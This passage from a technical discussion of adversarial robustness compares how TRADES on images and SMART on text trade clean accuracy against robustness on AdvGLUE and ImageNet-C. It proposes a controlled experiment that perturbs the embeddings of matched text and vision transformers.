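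Pretraining on a huge dataset also takes far more computation than fine-tuning, but many users can download the result. They often have to choose between a better pretrained model and adversarial fine-tuning of the one they have, and on these two benchmarks the better model is usually the safer choice. This doesn't hold for deliberate attacks on images, since neither ResNet-50's extra images nor CLIP's large-scale pretraining protected against them.

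### One method on both benchmarks

No published study appears to have applied the same adversarial training method to both AdvGLUE and ImageNet-C. The contrast between text and images therefore comes from experiments that differ in their networks, starting points, perturbations and how the radius was chosen.

TRADES, which was used on images, and SMART, which was used on text, come closest to sharing a method, since both penalize unstable predictions. TRADES lowered clean accuracy and SMART mostly didn't, but their training setups also differed. Zhang and colleagues trained TRADES at a perturbation radius meant to make the model withstand attacks, while SMART started from a pretrained model and used a perturbation size that researchers could tune for accuracy.

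A direct test could use two pretrained transformers of similar size, one for text and one for images. Researchers could apply the same penalty to the input embeddings of both, because a vision transformer also turns image patches into vectors. They could set the radius as a fraction of the typical embedding's length and increase it in the same steps for both models, with random perturbations of equal size as a control. If the image model still lost clean accuracy at a smaller relative radius than the text model, the difference would be harder to explain by tuning alone.
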